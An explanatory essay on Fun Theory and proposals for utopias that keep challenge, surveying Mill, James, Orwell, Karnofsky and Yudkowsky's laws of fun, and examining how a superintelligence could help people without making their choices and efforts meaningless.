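# Fun Theory and designs for a utopia that keeps challenge

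## Why a world without problems might be a bad place to live

Fun Theory is the study of what would make life worth living once people had everything they needed, and whether those things could ever run out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set it out in a series of blog posts in 2008 and 2009. He called the future he wanted a Eutopia, a place that would be good to live in and not just sound good when described. His posts belong to a larger literature in moral philosophy, economics and AI safety on what would make the far future go well. The works that *Liberalism Forever* (2026) cites from that literature are mostly about ways of missing a good future, such as AI development slowly taking power out of human hands or bad values becoming permanent. Fun Theory instead starts from the assumption that things go well and machines meet every human need. People might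 then have nothing difficult left to do, so some philosophers and futurists have proposed designs for a society that keeps difficulty on purpose.

### Two early doubts: Mill and James

John Stuart Mill described an early version of this worry in his *Autobiography* (1873). Since first reading Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, he had wanted to reform the world. He had staked his happiness on that aim because it seemed safe, as he could always make progress without ever finishing. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and in a low mood, he imagined that every change in institutions and opinions he was working for had happened at that instant. He asked himself, "Would this be a great joy and happiness to you?" and answered no. Because the end no longer appealed to him, he could see no reason to care about the means, and he went through that winter's work by force of habit.

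One depressed young man is thin evidence about utopia, and Mill had other explanations to hand. He blamed his education, which had tied his pleasure to the public good by praise and blame, and had then trained him to analyse everything until the tie wore through. But he also thought that the flaw in his own life must be a flaw in life itself. If the reformers succeeded, and everyone was free and physically comfortable, would the pleasures of life survive without "struggle and privation" to keep them up? He even worried about music. An octave has only so many notes, they combine in only so many ways, few of the combinations are beautiful, and composers had probably found most of those already. There might be no room for many more Mozarts. (The older Mill could see the comedy in this, though the same fear returns in arguments over whether an endless life would become boring.)

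Mill's recovery is as relevant here as his crisis. He first felt relief while reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, in which a boy promises his bereaved family that he will be everything to them. The lasting cure came in 1828 from Wordsworth's poems, which gave him a kind of pleasure that did not depend on struggle and would grow richer with every improvement in the human condition. He came to believe that comfort need not destroy enjoyment, so long as people cultivate their feelings as well as their power to act. His friend John Roebuck, a man of action by temperament, rejected this view. They argued about it at their debating society over two evenings, with Roebuck defending Byron and Mill defending Wordsworth.

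Mill also concluded that most people find happiness only by aiming at something other than their own happiness. He counted an art or pursuit followed for its own sake among such aims, so his advice does not obviously fail in a world with nothing left to reform, though that world would offer fewer aims.

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, described a similar doubt in "What Makes a Life Significant", an essay in his 1899 book *Talks to Teachers*. He had visited Chautauqua, a summer gathering for adult education on a lake in New York State. It had a college, a chorus of seven hundred voices, every kind of sport and a daily popular lecture, but no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James went for a day out of curiosity and stayed for a week, spellbound. When he left, he was surprised to feel relieved and to wish for "something primordial and savage" to set the balance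 straight. He concluded that Chautauqua lacked what he called precipitousness, a mixture of strain, intensity and danger, because the good side had already won there and no sign of the battle remained.

Then, on the train to Buffalo, he saw a workman high on the edge of an iron structure, and it struck him that he had been looking at life as a spectator. The heroism he missed was all around him, in mines and cattle yards, on freight trains, and among firemen.

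The story is weaker evidence against utopia than people sometimes think. James enjoyed the week while he was living it. His disgust came afterwards, and much of it was about what the place was like to look at rather than to live in. The example of the workman also raises a problem for putting danger back by design. He was up there because somebody wanted the thing built. Without that need he would be performing a stunt, and it is not clear that a stunt would have moved James.

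### Why imagined utopias sound dull

George Orwell, writing as John Freeman in the London weekly *Tribune* in December 1943, found no imagined paradise where an ordinary person would want to live. He considered the ideal societies of H. G. Wells and William Morris, the wise horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, the Christian heaven and several pagan ones. Their inhabitants, he wrote, "seem to have no spontaneous gaiety". By contrast, the Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol*, who are poor but for once have enough to eat, do convince the reader that they are happy.

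Orwell concluded that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except as a contrast with something worse. Medieval songs about spring were cheerful because winter had meant months of salt pork in a smoky hut. He compared the designers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. They took a relief that was valuable because it was temporary and tried to make it last forever. Orwell still wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's tubercular leg would be unthinkable. He thought the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, and he advised socialists to leave the details of the future alone.

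People still complain that utopias are boring. *The Utopian Imagination* (2024) finds that most literary utopias are boring in their utopian parts, and that the excitement comes from familiar kinds of bad things, never from benefits such as excellent healthcare.

All of this concerns reading about utopia, and a place that is dull to read about can still be pleasant to live in. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, draws on this distinction in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*. He thinks descriptions of utopia put readers off for three reasons. They sound dull, because conflict and challenge give people much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships. They sound homogeneous, because writers struggle to picture a whole population living in very different ways, and one way of life for everybody starts to feel totalitarian. And they sound alien, because readers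 value many things about their present lives that they could not name, and notice that something is missing. He thinks the problem lies in the descriptions rather than in utopia itself. An accurate description of life today might have horrified most people a thousand years ago, although life is probably much better now.

Karnofsky also asked several hundred people online to rate descriptions of utopias out of 5, using the most appealing ones he could find and some he wrote himself. None averaged as high as 4. One built around government did very badly. The highest-rated one promised people the freedom to do whatever they liked so long as they did not interfere with anyone else, which surprised him because the respondents leaned heavily to the political left. Single features scored far higher than whole worlds. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he reported that the statements that no one goes hungry,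 that there is no violent conflict and that there is no discrimination by race or gender all scored 4.5 or more.

So people approve of the parts of a utopia but balk at the whole, as both Orwell and Karnofsky would expect. The survey doesn't show much more than that. *What if AI development goes well*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the result as a sign that people prefer utopias with room for many ways of life. Perhaps they do, but the winning description also promised that everyone could afford whatever they wanted and would feel happy and fulfilled, with strong friendships, so the score doesn't show how much freedom contributed to its appeal. The description also assumes that its inhabitants would be fulfilled, which is what Mill doubted.

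In one of Karnofsky's sketches of a utopia, nobody has to work for food or medicine, and people make careers out of art, games and science. Some fail at their ambitions, and people still feel jealous and disappointed. He then imagines that meditation and similar practices have removed most of this distress, and finds that the world already sounds a little duller.

### What superintelligence changes

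Older utopias still had some scarcity. In the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel *Walden Two*, members of the community work an average of four hours a day and earn extra leisure by taking on less pleasant jobs. The designer of such a community has to share out goods and chores fairly, but doesn't have to add difficulty, because the chores already provide some.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, including designing machines. It could design machines that grow food, build houses and repair one another, and eventually none of this would need human labour. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* describes the result as material and cognitive abundance, with everyone extremely rich and well informed. The paper gives reasons other than boredom to doubt that this would be enough for a really good future. For example, people might still disagree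 about whether a small and very happy population is better than a vast one. Most paid work would disappear early. A reader who commented on *What if AI development goes well* expected advanced AI to end most productive employment even on conservative assumptions about its abilities.

Utopian writers thought that people freed from toil would study, look after one another and use their free time well. This answer worked because only people could do those things. A superintelligence would remove that basis, or at least weaken it. Someone who took up chemistry would be working on problems that the machine could solve quickly. A father sitting up with a sick child could hand over to a nurse that never tires and knows all of medicine. He might stay anyway, and the child might want him to, but the child's recovery would no longer depend on it. Even in leisure, a system that knew a woman's tastes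 well enough could choose her books, walks and company better than she could. She could still choose for herself, but getting a better result would no longer be a reason to take trouble over it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this condition deep redundancy.

The same post describes two aims for automation while discussing a 2021 World Economic Forum report. Society could automate the dull tasks and leave people the fulfilling jobs, the ones that call for empathy or critical thinking, or it could automate everything and let people enjoy their leisure. While machines are bad at the fulfilling jobs, people keep those jobs largely by default. Once machines are better at them too, people can keep them only if somebody decides to restrict the machines. After superintelligence, someone would have to choose to preserve the difficulty that used to be an ordinary part of life.

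### Four things a design might try to keep

People who want the future to stay difficult usually want it to include novelty, difficulty, real choices, and the possibility of failure. Novelty means meeting things that are new to the person. Difficulty means that success takes effort and skill near the limit of what a person has. A choice is real if a different decision would have led to a different outcome. Failure is possible if the person may not get what she was trying for.

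Novelty, difficulty, choice and the possibility of failure can occur separately. Suppose a device guides a cello student's hands through a new piece every morning. Her teacher picks the piece, and the device never lets her play a wrong note. She gets novelty but none of the other three. Now suppose she has no device and practises a single exercise, at a tempo that goes up whenever she can manage it, with a teacher so good that every pupil eventually masters it. This is hard for months, but it isn't new, the teacher has made all the decisions, and she cannot fail.

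Years later a friend asks her to play at a wedding, and she picks one of two tunes she has known for years. Her choice is real because it determines which tune the guests hear, though neither tune is new to her or hard, and neither could go wrong. If the local orchestra fills its one free seat each spring by drawing lots among all the pupils, as it has for as long as she has played, she may well fail to get the seat. But the draw takes no skill, it is the same every year, and nothing she decides affects it.

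A society could therefore supply plenty of any one of the four and still leave people without the others. Mill's fear about melodies was about novelty, and an endless supply of good new music would have resolved it. That would not have helped James, who had a new lecture every day at Chautauqua but missed strain and danger. Orwell's contrast is closest to possible failure, though not the same, because some days will be better than others in a world where things can go wrong. A superintelligence could produce novelty and difficulty on demand, much as the cello teacher does. But to leave people real choices and a chance of failing, it would sometimes have to withhold help even when it would do the most good.

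### The main positions

Yudkowsky, in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), would clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges, and would not have people live alongside vastly superior minds. Bernard Suits, a philosopher who wrote about games, thought that people with no needs left would spend their time playing them, and the philosopher John Danaher has applied this idea to a world where work is automated. Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia*, asks which purposes would remain if no human effort were necessary, and whether people could create new ones to strive for. Other writers see nothing worth keeping in hardship and would remove it, changing people if necessary so that they don't miss it. Still others would let each person choose how difficult life should be. Karnofsky, for example, sketches a waiting room with doors to four different worlds, where a citizen picks one and can arrange to come back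 and pick again.

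## Yudkowsky's Fun Theory: challenge, growth and lasting consequences

On a short web page, *Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky asked whether eternal life would be boring, and whether a transhuman, a person whose abilities technology has raised far beyond today's, would need artificial danger to enjoy life. He later tried to answer these questions in a series written over about six weeks. He published "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" on 17 December 2008 and condensed the series into the rules of *31 Laws of Fun* on 26 January 2009.

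Yudkowsky had several reasons for writing the posts. According to *Fun Theory*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the series, conservatives were using the prospect of endless boredom as a knockdown argument against longer lives. Yudkowsky worried that nobody would work for a future nobody could imagine wanting to live in. He also wanted to answer believers who say God permits suffering so that people can be free and self-reliant. He thought anyone designing a world for self-reliance would hardly have people lose both legs because another driver crashed into them.

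His remaining reason was to write down what people value and show how many separate things it includes. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists the posts as part of the "complexity of value thesis". On this view, human values don't reduce to one simple goal, and a future that a machine shaped around the wrong goal could be worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky wrote that people who picture a nonhuman future tend to remove something trivial, like the taste of peanut butter, but keep creatures that get bored with repetition and enjoy finishing a task. He thought those traits belonged to human brains, even though they feel universal, and that an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would care about none of them.

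A long list doesn't prove the thesis, because someone who thinks only pleasure matters can accept every item on it as a good way of producing pleasure. Yudkowsky answered this objection with examples such as love. He would want a real partner rather than a convincing chatbot, even if he could never tell the difference.

### Judging an ordinary day

*Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* tests a proposed paradise by imagining a typical day for someone who has lived there for a while, rather than the moment she first hears about it. A poor peasant would be delighted to learn that he need never work again and that the streets are gold, but two months later he might not be having much fun. Yudkowsky also warned against filling a utopia with things people feel they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns in heaven, which believers can hardly call dull. A reader who had spent two years at Bible college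 replied that the closing chapters of Revelation, where the Bible describes heaven, don't mention hymns. LessWrong members who later summarized the post concluded that no outside authority has ruled that the future mustn't be fun.

The test makes sense because of hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after circumstances change. But the test applies to Yudkowsky's proposals too. A life of fresh challenges also sounds good when first announced, and people might be tired of it by the second year.

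### What the laws protect

Most of the 31 laws protect one of a few things. Several protect effort and skill. People should face worthwhile challenges, become more formidable over time, and do interesting things with their own brains and bodies or with tools they know how to build. Hunter-gatherers whittled and played their own flutes, while the inhabitants of imagined futures mostly press buttons. Even telling someone a truth can do her a disservice if she was about to work it out. Other laws concern growth. People should have new experiences and lives that keep getting better, preferably in pleasantly surprising ways.

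Many of Yudkowsky's laws protect a person's standing. No god or machine should plan her life or outdo her in her own pursuits, and extra options can harm her even when she is free to refuse them. Yudkowsky noted that human ancestors lived in bands of around 50 and had some real control over their band's politics. By 2009 a person was competing with six billion others, and hardly anyone could talk a government out of a bad decision.

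Yudkowsky also wanted people to stay attached to the world and to one another. He would resist giving them artificially perfect lovers, because dealing with another mind is among the most complicated things anyone does. He meant a few of the laws to limit damage, for instance by favouring changes to people's surroundings over changes to their minds. The remaining third or so are advice on how to imagine a future. In one, he says that a better world would shock you at first, as the present would shock Benjamin Franklin. Yudkowsky said the list was incomplete and that he hadn't happened to write about humour.

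### Why making a game easier can spoil it

In "High Challenge", Yudkowsky takes a familiar prophecy to its logical conclusion. Machines will do all the work, including engineering, while people own the machines and sit back. People who get bored can play computer games far better than today's. But a good game contains tasks that take effort, so programs will take over when a player gets stuck or bored, or when a game is too advanced for her.

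Challenge seems to be part of what makes a game fun. If players only wanted gold and experience points, an easier game would be more fun because it would give them more of both per hour. It would then be a waste for one programmer to work on making the game harder while another works on making it easier. But the easiest possible game would be a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever, and that wouldn't be fun.

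Nobody wants that, so the reasoning that led to it contains a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake is to treat effort as merely something to put up with in order to get the gold. He sees a computer game as a kind of synthetic work, and people who leave their jobs to play one as looking for better work. He therefore advises futurists to replace low-quality work with high-quality work rather than get rid of work altogether.

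This is a good argument against the idea that effort is always a drawback. It doesn't show how much effort people want, or whether they want it in everything they do. Someone who plays for the story, or to unwind after a hard day, may prefer the easy setting. Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about this. One had spent just over a thousand hours in three years on *World of Warcraft*, an online fantasy game, and attributed its appeal to clear goals and steady, small rewards. Another fully enjoyed a game only after failing repeatedly and then getting good at it.

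### Valuing the course of events

Yudkowsky made the general point by distinguishing two kinds of goals. Some concern a 3D state, which is how the world is at one moment. Others concern a 4D state, which is a whole stretch of time, including how things came about. If two histories end in the same state, someone who values only end states must rank them equally, while someone who values courses of events can prefer one to the other.

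For example, two women stand on a summit, one who climbed it and one who came by helicopter. A reader objected that memories are physical, so a snapshot of the present already includes the difference between them. That is true in most real cases, so to separate the two views we have to give the passenger perfect false memories of the climb, including the ache in her legs. Anyone who values only the present state must then say that she has everything the climber has. Yudkowsky would disagree, because he wants the effort itself to be real. In a race, he wrote, it matters that the other runners are real, that you use your own skill and willpower, and that no outside power has decided the winner. He thought a race between robot cars would be a purer contest for their designers, since runners don't design their own legs. When readers pointed out that people don't design their own brains either,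 he replied that he hadn't claimed the contest would be completely pure.

Yudkowsky didn't apply this to everything. If you had worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer, learning skills and making friends along the way, and an alien superintelligence offered you one for thirty dollars, you would take it. Even one patient's suffering outweighs any fun you might have had in finding the cure yourself. Such goals are worth pursuing now, but they are finished once people achieve them. For the long run, he wanted goals that are good to pursue as well as to reach.

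### Why a string of excellent games is not a life story

In "Emotional Involvement", Yudkowsky rejected the idea of spending eternity playing one difficult game after another, even though such games would satisfy everything in "High Challenge". Some video games had brought him to tears, but none had moved him as much as significantly helping one real person. When you put a game away, what happened in it has no further effects, unless it changed how you think. A life of such games would be a series of disconnected episodes, however hard or beautiful each was.

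He attributed the weakness of these feelings to evolution. People feel strong emotions about events that once had large effects on survival and reproduction, such as falling in love, having a child, or watching a tiger chase that child. A good future would eliminate such dangers, along with the terror and relief they cause. Each time this happens and nothing replaces those feelings, life becomes a little less involving. Yudkowsky tentatively proposed working out what the major events of a future life would be, then giving people feelings about those events in proportion to their long-term effects. This would mean altering minds, which he considered far riskier than altering surroundings. He suggested creating a child as one such event, but mostly declined to speculate about others.

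A reader who commented on *31 Laws of Fun* thought Yudkowsky had underrated games, since people can apply what they learn in one virtual experience to the next, talk about it afterwards, and compete or cooperate in it. This seems right, and online games support it. *Fun Theory in EverQuest*, a player's account of another online fantasy world, describes groups that pursued shared goals single-mindedly, even though the goals were mostly to collect experience points and loot. Such groups can build loyalties and reputations that outlast any one session. Yudkowsky's complaint therefore applies best to games where nothing carries over after the player leaves, and has less to do with whether the world is virtual.

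### How much failure should hurt

If actions have lasting consequences, some of those consequences will be bad. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky considered the argument that every good life needs some pain, because a world without pain contains no stories worth reading and nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about.

Yudkowsky didn't accept it as it stands, because the best life and the best story are judged by different standards. Most people go years without the kind of danger found in stories, such as assassins shooting at them, and don't miss it. Still, he found stories in which everything goes right almost physically unpleasant, and wondered whether a life like that would feel the same. He suggested that the problem with such stories might be a lack of striving rather than a lack of pain.

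Yudkowsky also noticed that human bodies produce pain much more easily than pleasure. In thirty seconds, an unskilled torturer with simple tools can cause more pain than a brilliant lover could make up for in half an hour. Perhaps the great stories are tragedies because happiness isn't intense enough to come through on the page. Yudkowsky guessed that people who never felt real pain would not come to find small discomforts unbearable. He pointed to people born unable to feel pain, who have to check themselves for cuts and burns. He had never heard that they found a shortage of pleasure intolerable, but this is weak evidence, since he was only reporting what he hadn't heard.

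Yudkowsky preferred to remove the kind of pain that destroys a mind, make people stronger, and keep other pain. There would still be broken legs and broken hearts, "but no broken people". Penalties would be proportionate to mistakes. Touching a hot stove might give you a painful blister, but glancing away for two seconds would not put you in a wheelchair for life. He called this the path of courage, and admitted that he might favour it only because a world without any pain frightened him. The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering altogether, and Yudkowsky thought this was probably feasible. A child who grew up without cancer or slavery might not see why heartbreak should stay, and Yudkowsky ended the post by saying that he didn't know.

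### Altruists with nobody to rescue

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Higher Purpose*, asks what altruists would do if everyone were safe, a worry that had troubled Mill. He dislikes the advice that unhappy people should pick a cause to cheer themselves up. In his view, someone acquires a real purpose by looking outward, as when she sees an old woman in the street, realises that a hundred thousand people die of old age every day, and sets out to do something about it. Nobody with that sort of purpose would want more victims in order to keep busy.

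Yudkowsky did not want to preserve emergencies for people to solve. He suggested that a friendly superintelligence should fix every problem where solving it quickly matters more than having humans solve it. Altruists would still have friends, family, truth, art and freedom to care about. One commenter added that the pleasure of serving people doesn't depend on danger, since entertaining people also serves them.

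This answers the fear that people would end up caring only about themselves. It does less to show that their help would do any good when a superintelligence could help better. Yudkowsky saw that this would be a major change for altruists, but *Higher Purpose* sets it aside because nobody lives in that world yet.

### Redesigning a surgeon's life

Under these rules, a heart surgeon would no longer do paperwork or work night shifts, because they are drudgery. Her cases would get harder as she got better. She would use instruments that she understood and had partly made herself, and no vastly superior machine would be operating on patients in the next room. She would know her patients and still run into them years later, so she would see the lasting effects of her work.

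Another rule limits the penalties for mistakes. Two seconds of inattention must not lead to a death, least of all someone else's. A hot stove at least burns the person who makes the mistake, but a surgeon's slip can kill her patient. A machine could stand by to reverse any slip, but the more completely it protected her patients, the less her skill would matter. With full protection, her skill would make almost no difference to them, and her actions would lose the lasting consequences that Fun Theory also requires. Removing the machine would restore those consequences, but patients would again die from her mistakes.

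By the standard of *Higher Purpose*, the patients come first, since fixing a failing heart immediately matters more than having a human fix it. The machine should therefore do the heart surgery, and the surgeon needs other work where the stakes are real but not terrible. She might alter the voices of singers who want to reach notes nobody has reached. They would choose her for her taste and live with the result for years, and if she failed, they would lose a season of singing.

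A farmer would be easier to provide for than the surgeon, because the urgent part of his work, feeding people, can be separated from the rest. Machines can make sure that nobody goes hungry and still leave him an orchard that takes fifteen years to become productive. A late frost would then leave the village without cider, but it would still have food. But the farmer and the surgeon would both need customers who don't ask a machine for something better, or a machine that does not supply it.

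Yudkowsky knew that the rules were hard to satisfy together, and he left their joint solution "as an exercise to the reader" for the time being. *A Formula for Fun* is a later attempt to write such wishes as a mathematical objective. It sets out two that conflict: a floor, so that no being is left in misery, and a ceiling, so that somewhere life reaches real heights. The objective assumes one theory of value, and a further layer allows for the chance that the theory is mistaken. A formula like this makes the conflict explicit, but somebody still has to decide how far to lower the ceiling to raise the floor. In the surgeon's case, that would mean putting a number on how much of a patient's safety her sense of purpose is worth.

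### Taste, or advice for novelists?

These rules may reflect no more than Yudkowsky's own taste. He writes fiction, and many of his examples come from novels and computer games. He addressed the laws to "the would-be author or futurist" and told anyone planning a story about Eutopia to read at least three books on writing. In *Eutopia is Scary* he admitted that he felt something like revulsion when he tried to write such a story, because it seemed self-indulgent to build a world that suited him and probably wouldn't suit other people as well.

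The laws are more than advice for novelists, because Yudkowsky repeatedly noted where fiction and life differ. He thought a story for human readers needs pain, but he left open whether life does. Some of the literary advice still applies to life. He told authors that life will never become boringly easy for characters who can make things difficult for each other. The same is true of real people, and no designer has to arrange the difficulty.

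The objection that the laws are a matter of taste is harder to answer. Yudkowsky ultimately justified them by what people would want for themselves and others after thinking it over. Each law is therefore a guess about human wishes, and a reader who thinks it over and wants something else is evidence against it. Some readers on LessWrong do want something else. They care mainly about how their experiences feel, whatever causes them, and one of them considers it lucky not to need new jokes to be happy.

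In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) borrowed Yudkowsky's term "fun space", meaning all the activities that might not be boring, and asked which parts of it different kinds of mind, human and nonhuman, could reach. On their approach, Yudkowsky's remarks about bands of 50 people or surroundings that resemble the savanna apply only to creatures with brains like ours. Even for those creatures, whether difficulty makes life better is partly a question for experiments, and Yudkowsky argued mostly from examples.

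## How a superintelligence could help without running people's lives

The farmer and the surgeon would both need a machine that holds back some of the help it could give. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky tried to work out which help to hold back, starting from the fact that judges follow the decisions of earlier judges. This practice annoyed him until he learned the usual justification for it. He had taken it for reverence towards the past, even though later judges know more and no good engineer treats old designs as binding. The justification is that predictable courts let people sign contracts and make plans knowing how the law will treat them. On this view, the law exists to give people a stable setting in which to improve their own lives, not to make the world perfect. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might do something similar.

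### Two ways help can do harm

People steer their lives by making the outcomes they want more likely, and a helper steers in roughly the same direction. Human helpers leave plenty undone because even clever parents can't predict their children's lives in any detail. A superintelligence might see every connection between what a woman does and what happens to her, and act on all of them before she does.

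Yudkowsky saw two dangers in this. Help can be so strong that the outcome loses its counterfactual dependence on the person's choices, and she would end up in the same place whatever she did. Help can also be so reliable that people stop trying. His example was children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who have plenty they could do but little they need to do. (Not all of them go to waste, so he thought temperament must matter too.)

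Help can make a person's effort irrelevant to the result, and expecting help can make a person stop trying. Either can happen without the other. If a tutor secretly corrects the answers on a student's exam, the student may work very hard for a grade she was always going to get. If she wrongly believes the tutor will correct them, she may stop working and fail.

A superintelligence could tell people that no help is coming, then help anyway, so that they don't relax in expectation of it. Yudkowsky remarked that this kind of lie hadn't worked too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie better, but he didn't want to be fooled even by a perfect lie. He wanted to steer his own life, not just believe that he was. The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether this meant two people in identical brain states could be having different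 amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said yes, because by "fun" he meant whatever makes a life worth living, which can include facts the person doesn't know.

### A million dollars with and without effort

Suppose a powerful AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 this year. It foresees that you will earn $999,750 without its help, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest. You seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself, but the AI would have given you the whole million if it had foreseen that you would do nothing all year.

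Now suppose a different AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 and lets you earn the rest, so that you finish with $1,999,750. Yudkowsky wrote the example as an argument between two views. On one of them, this AI has interfered less with your life than the first, even though it gave you 4,000 times as much money.

Let *e* be what you earn by your own efforts. The AI that tops you up leaves you with max(1,000,000, *e*), the larger of the two. The AI that gives a flat million leaves you with 1,000,000 + *e*. Yudkowsky's example leaves out another policy, a low floor of max(100,000, *e*), which only rescues people from doing very badly.

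| Your own earnings | Top-up to $1,000,000 | Flat gift of $1,000,000 | Floor of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | $100,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 | $1,200,000 |

With the top-up, your total doesn't change until you earn more than a million, so doubling your earnings from $250,000 to $500,000 gains you nothing. With the flat gift, every dollar you earn adds a dollar to your total. With the low floor, people who earn more than $100,000 get no help and keep everything they add, but someone who goes from $40,000 to $80,000 is no better off. A small flat gift, 100,000 + *e*, would fix that. It would also give money to people who don't need it, which matters to a government but hardly to a superintelligence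 that has already made everyone rich.

The flat million does well at preserving the link between choice and outcome, but less well at keeping people trying. If you could earn $999,750 but stay in bed, the flat gift still leaves you with about half of what you would have had, which is enough to be comfortable. Under the low floor, you would have about a tenth. So the most generous policy that preserves the link may not be the best one, and we can't work out from the formulas how much less people would try when they are already comfortable.

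### Does it matter that the AI leaves?

An obvious defence of the AI that topped you up is that it gave you $250 and then left. From then on your total is 250 + *e*, so you will have $250 if you do nothing all year, and anything beyond that is up to you.

This is true of everything that happens after the gift. The formula max(1,000,000, *e*) also covers the AI's decision about how much to give. The gift is a million minus the AI's forecast of your earnings, so if the forecast is always right, the gift and the earnings always add up to at least a million. The AI's defender and the critic disagree about what would have happened if you hadn't worked, because the defender holds the $250 fixed while the critic holds fixed the AI's policy of making up any shortfall.

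Yudkowsky's critic appeals to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very accurate predictor shows you a closed box and an open box with a small sum in it. The closed box contains a million dollars if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Taking both always gets you the small sum plus whatever is in the closed box, but people who take both nearly always find the closed box empty. The critic would take only the closed box, because he treats the prediction as depending on his decision. In the same way, he says, the AI would have given him a million if he had decided not to work. Someone who would take both boxes has no reason to accept this claim.

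If the AI makes a new forecast every January, letting your work slide will make the next gift larger. Your income will then stay at a million by ordinary cause and effect, with no need to invoke Newcomb's problem. The defence therefore works only for an AI that leaves for good, and a superintelligence that looks after people for centuries would not leave.

One reader made a better reply: you still choose between two lives, even if both end with the same bank balance. If you go after wealth, you get a pittance and a career, and if you don't, you get a fortune and an idle year. Someone who builds up a boatyard on the way to $999,750 has boats, skills and customers that the idler lacks. But this holds only if money is the AI's only target. If the AI also had targets for her skills and friendships, and made up every shortfall, her choices would make less and less difference to her life.

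The critic's view has an odd consequence. Suppose an AI gives you the flat million because it has calculated that you will then end up with exactly $1,999,750, the total it wants for you. The critic now objects, although you receive the same money on the same day. The defender asks how a friendly AI can help anyone who cares about the exact reasoning behind a gift. Yudkowsky accepted the consequence. He didn't mind who cured cancer, but in his own life he cared how he reached an outcome. A reader offered a less mysterious account, in which the important thing is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. Another added that differences in outcome should be proportional to differences in effort. On that account, you need to know the AI's policy but don't have to approve of its reasoning.

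### Better rules for everyone

Yudkowsky proposed that the superintelligence give people a world with better rules and otherwise not interfere. The rules would be stable, clear enough for people to use, and the same for everyone, with no help tailored to individuals. He compared them to gravity. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learned to build aeroplanes that stay up rather than praying for them not to fall. If the world contained anything like a god, people would pray to it. Yudkowsky offered his proposal as a minimum that any other design should at least match.

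One reader saw a parallel with welfare payments. He was nearly certain he would prefer a fixed rule, with a set amount each week for a set number of weeks, to an official who decided whether the money would only encourage him to laze around the house.

Still, a rule can be stable, simple and equal and do the same damage as the AI with the $250. A law that topped everyone up to a million dollars would make effort just as pointless below that line, so the content of the rules matters as much as their form. The way the superintelligence chose the rules would also matter. If it compared them by looking up how each person's life would turn out under each one, then by the critic's standard it would have chosen those lives. To avoid that, it would have to choose to judge rules only by their broad effects, as human lawmakers must.

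Rules good enough to protect people might be too complex for them to understand. A reader pointed out that the improvements people want, unlike the law of gravity, depend on complicated human ideas, so a system that applied them might need to be intelligent. People could then be living in a world controlled by an alien mind, though a friendly one. He thought it might be better for the system to seem like a person, because human brains are good at predicting people.

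A superintelligence could make a river in which nobody can drown by accident. A child could understand this rule and rely on it, even if no engineer could understand the machinery. But the rule would also have to cover a diver who wants to stay down longer than is safe, and a drunk who insists that he meant to jump. Each exception made for the good of people like these would make it harder to predict what the river will do.

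Yudkowsky replied that a rule can be simple for humans without being simple in itself. A judge's thinking is far more complicated than Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism in a few lines, but people find the judge easier to predict because they can think similar thoughts themselves. He added that it doesn't matter how incomprehensible the process behind the rules is, as long as people can understand the rules themselves.

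This is a good answer for ordinary cases, but human law suggests that many cases are not ordinary. Yudkowsky gave modern legal systems a failing mark because nobody can know all the regulations any more, and he proposed that one person should be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. A reader sketched a tax code of about a page, listing income bands and a few deductions. Someone asked whether each rate applied to all of a person's income or only to the part inside the band. Someone else asked how the page defined income, and noted that a single popular American tax credit takes up several pages. A superintelligence could no doubt draft better laws than Congress, but it would still have to choose between short rules that leave hard cases open and long rules that settle them.

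Another reader rejected the whole arrangement. He said he would lose all motivation to work if he knew that someone had made the rules easier than those of an independent life. He wanted fundamental choices, but the scheme offered only choices within somebody else's design. Yudkowsky's remedy doesn't solve this problem. Gravity is easier to accept than a designed rule, perhaps because nobody chose it.

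### The corridor past the enemies

In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky argued that an extra option can hurt people, although they usually assume it can't because anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. He agreed that it shouldn't hurt ideally rational agents in ideal situations, but comparing options takes time, so even a sensible agent can be worse off with more of them. He noted that you could write an unbeatable chess program in one line of code if the winning move were the only legal one. For human beings, extra options can also bring regret and temptation. Here he relied on experiments about choice and temptation, though a reader later pointed to research that found no significant effect from having more choices.

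Yudkowsky's best example was a game in which each level has a long, difficult route to the goal. Beside it runs a corridor that avoids all the enemies, where you get every item and all the experience you would have won by fighting. You can always see the corridor, but you never take it, because you bought the game for its difficulty. Yudkowsky asked whether the game wouldn't still be less fun. He also imagined a Devil who makes a man miserable by offering him wishes he always refuses, so the Devil never has to grant one.

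The corridor is a bypass, a way to get a result without meeting the challenge that normally leads to it. Yudkowsky argues that a bypass can spoil a challenge even for people who never use it. If he is right, a superintelligence that grants requests does some harm just by being available. A woman learning to design bridges, for example, would know at every step that she could ask for the finished design and have it within hours.

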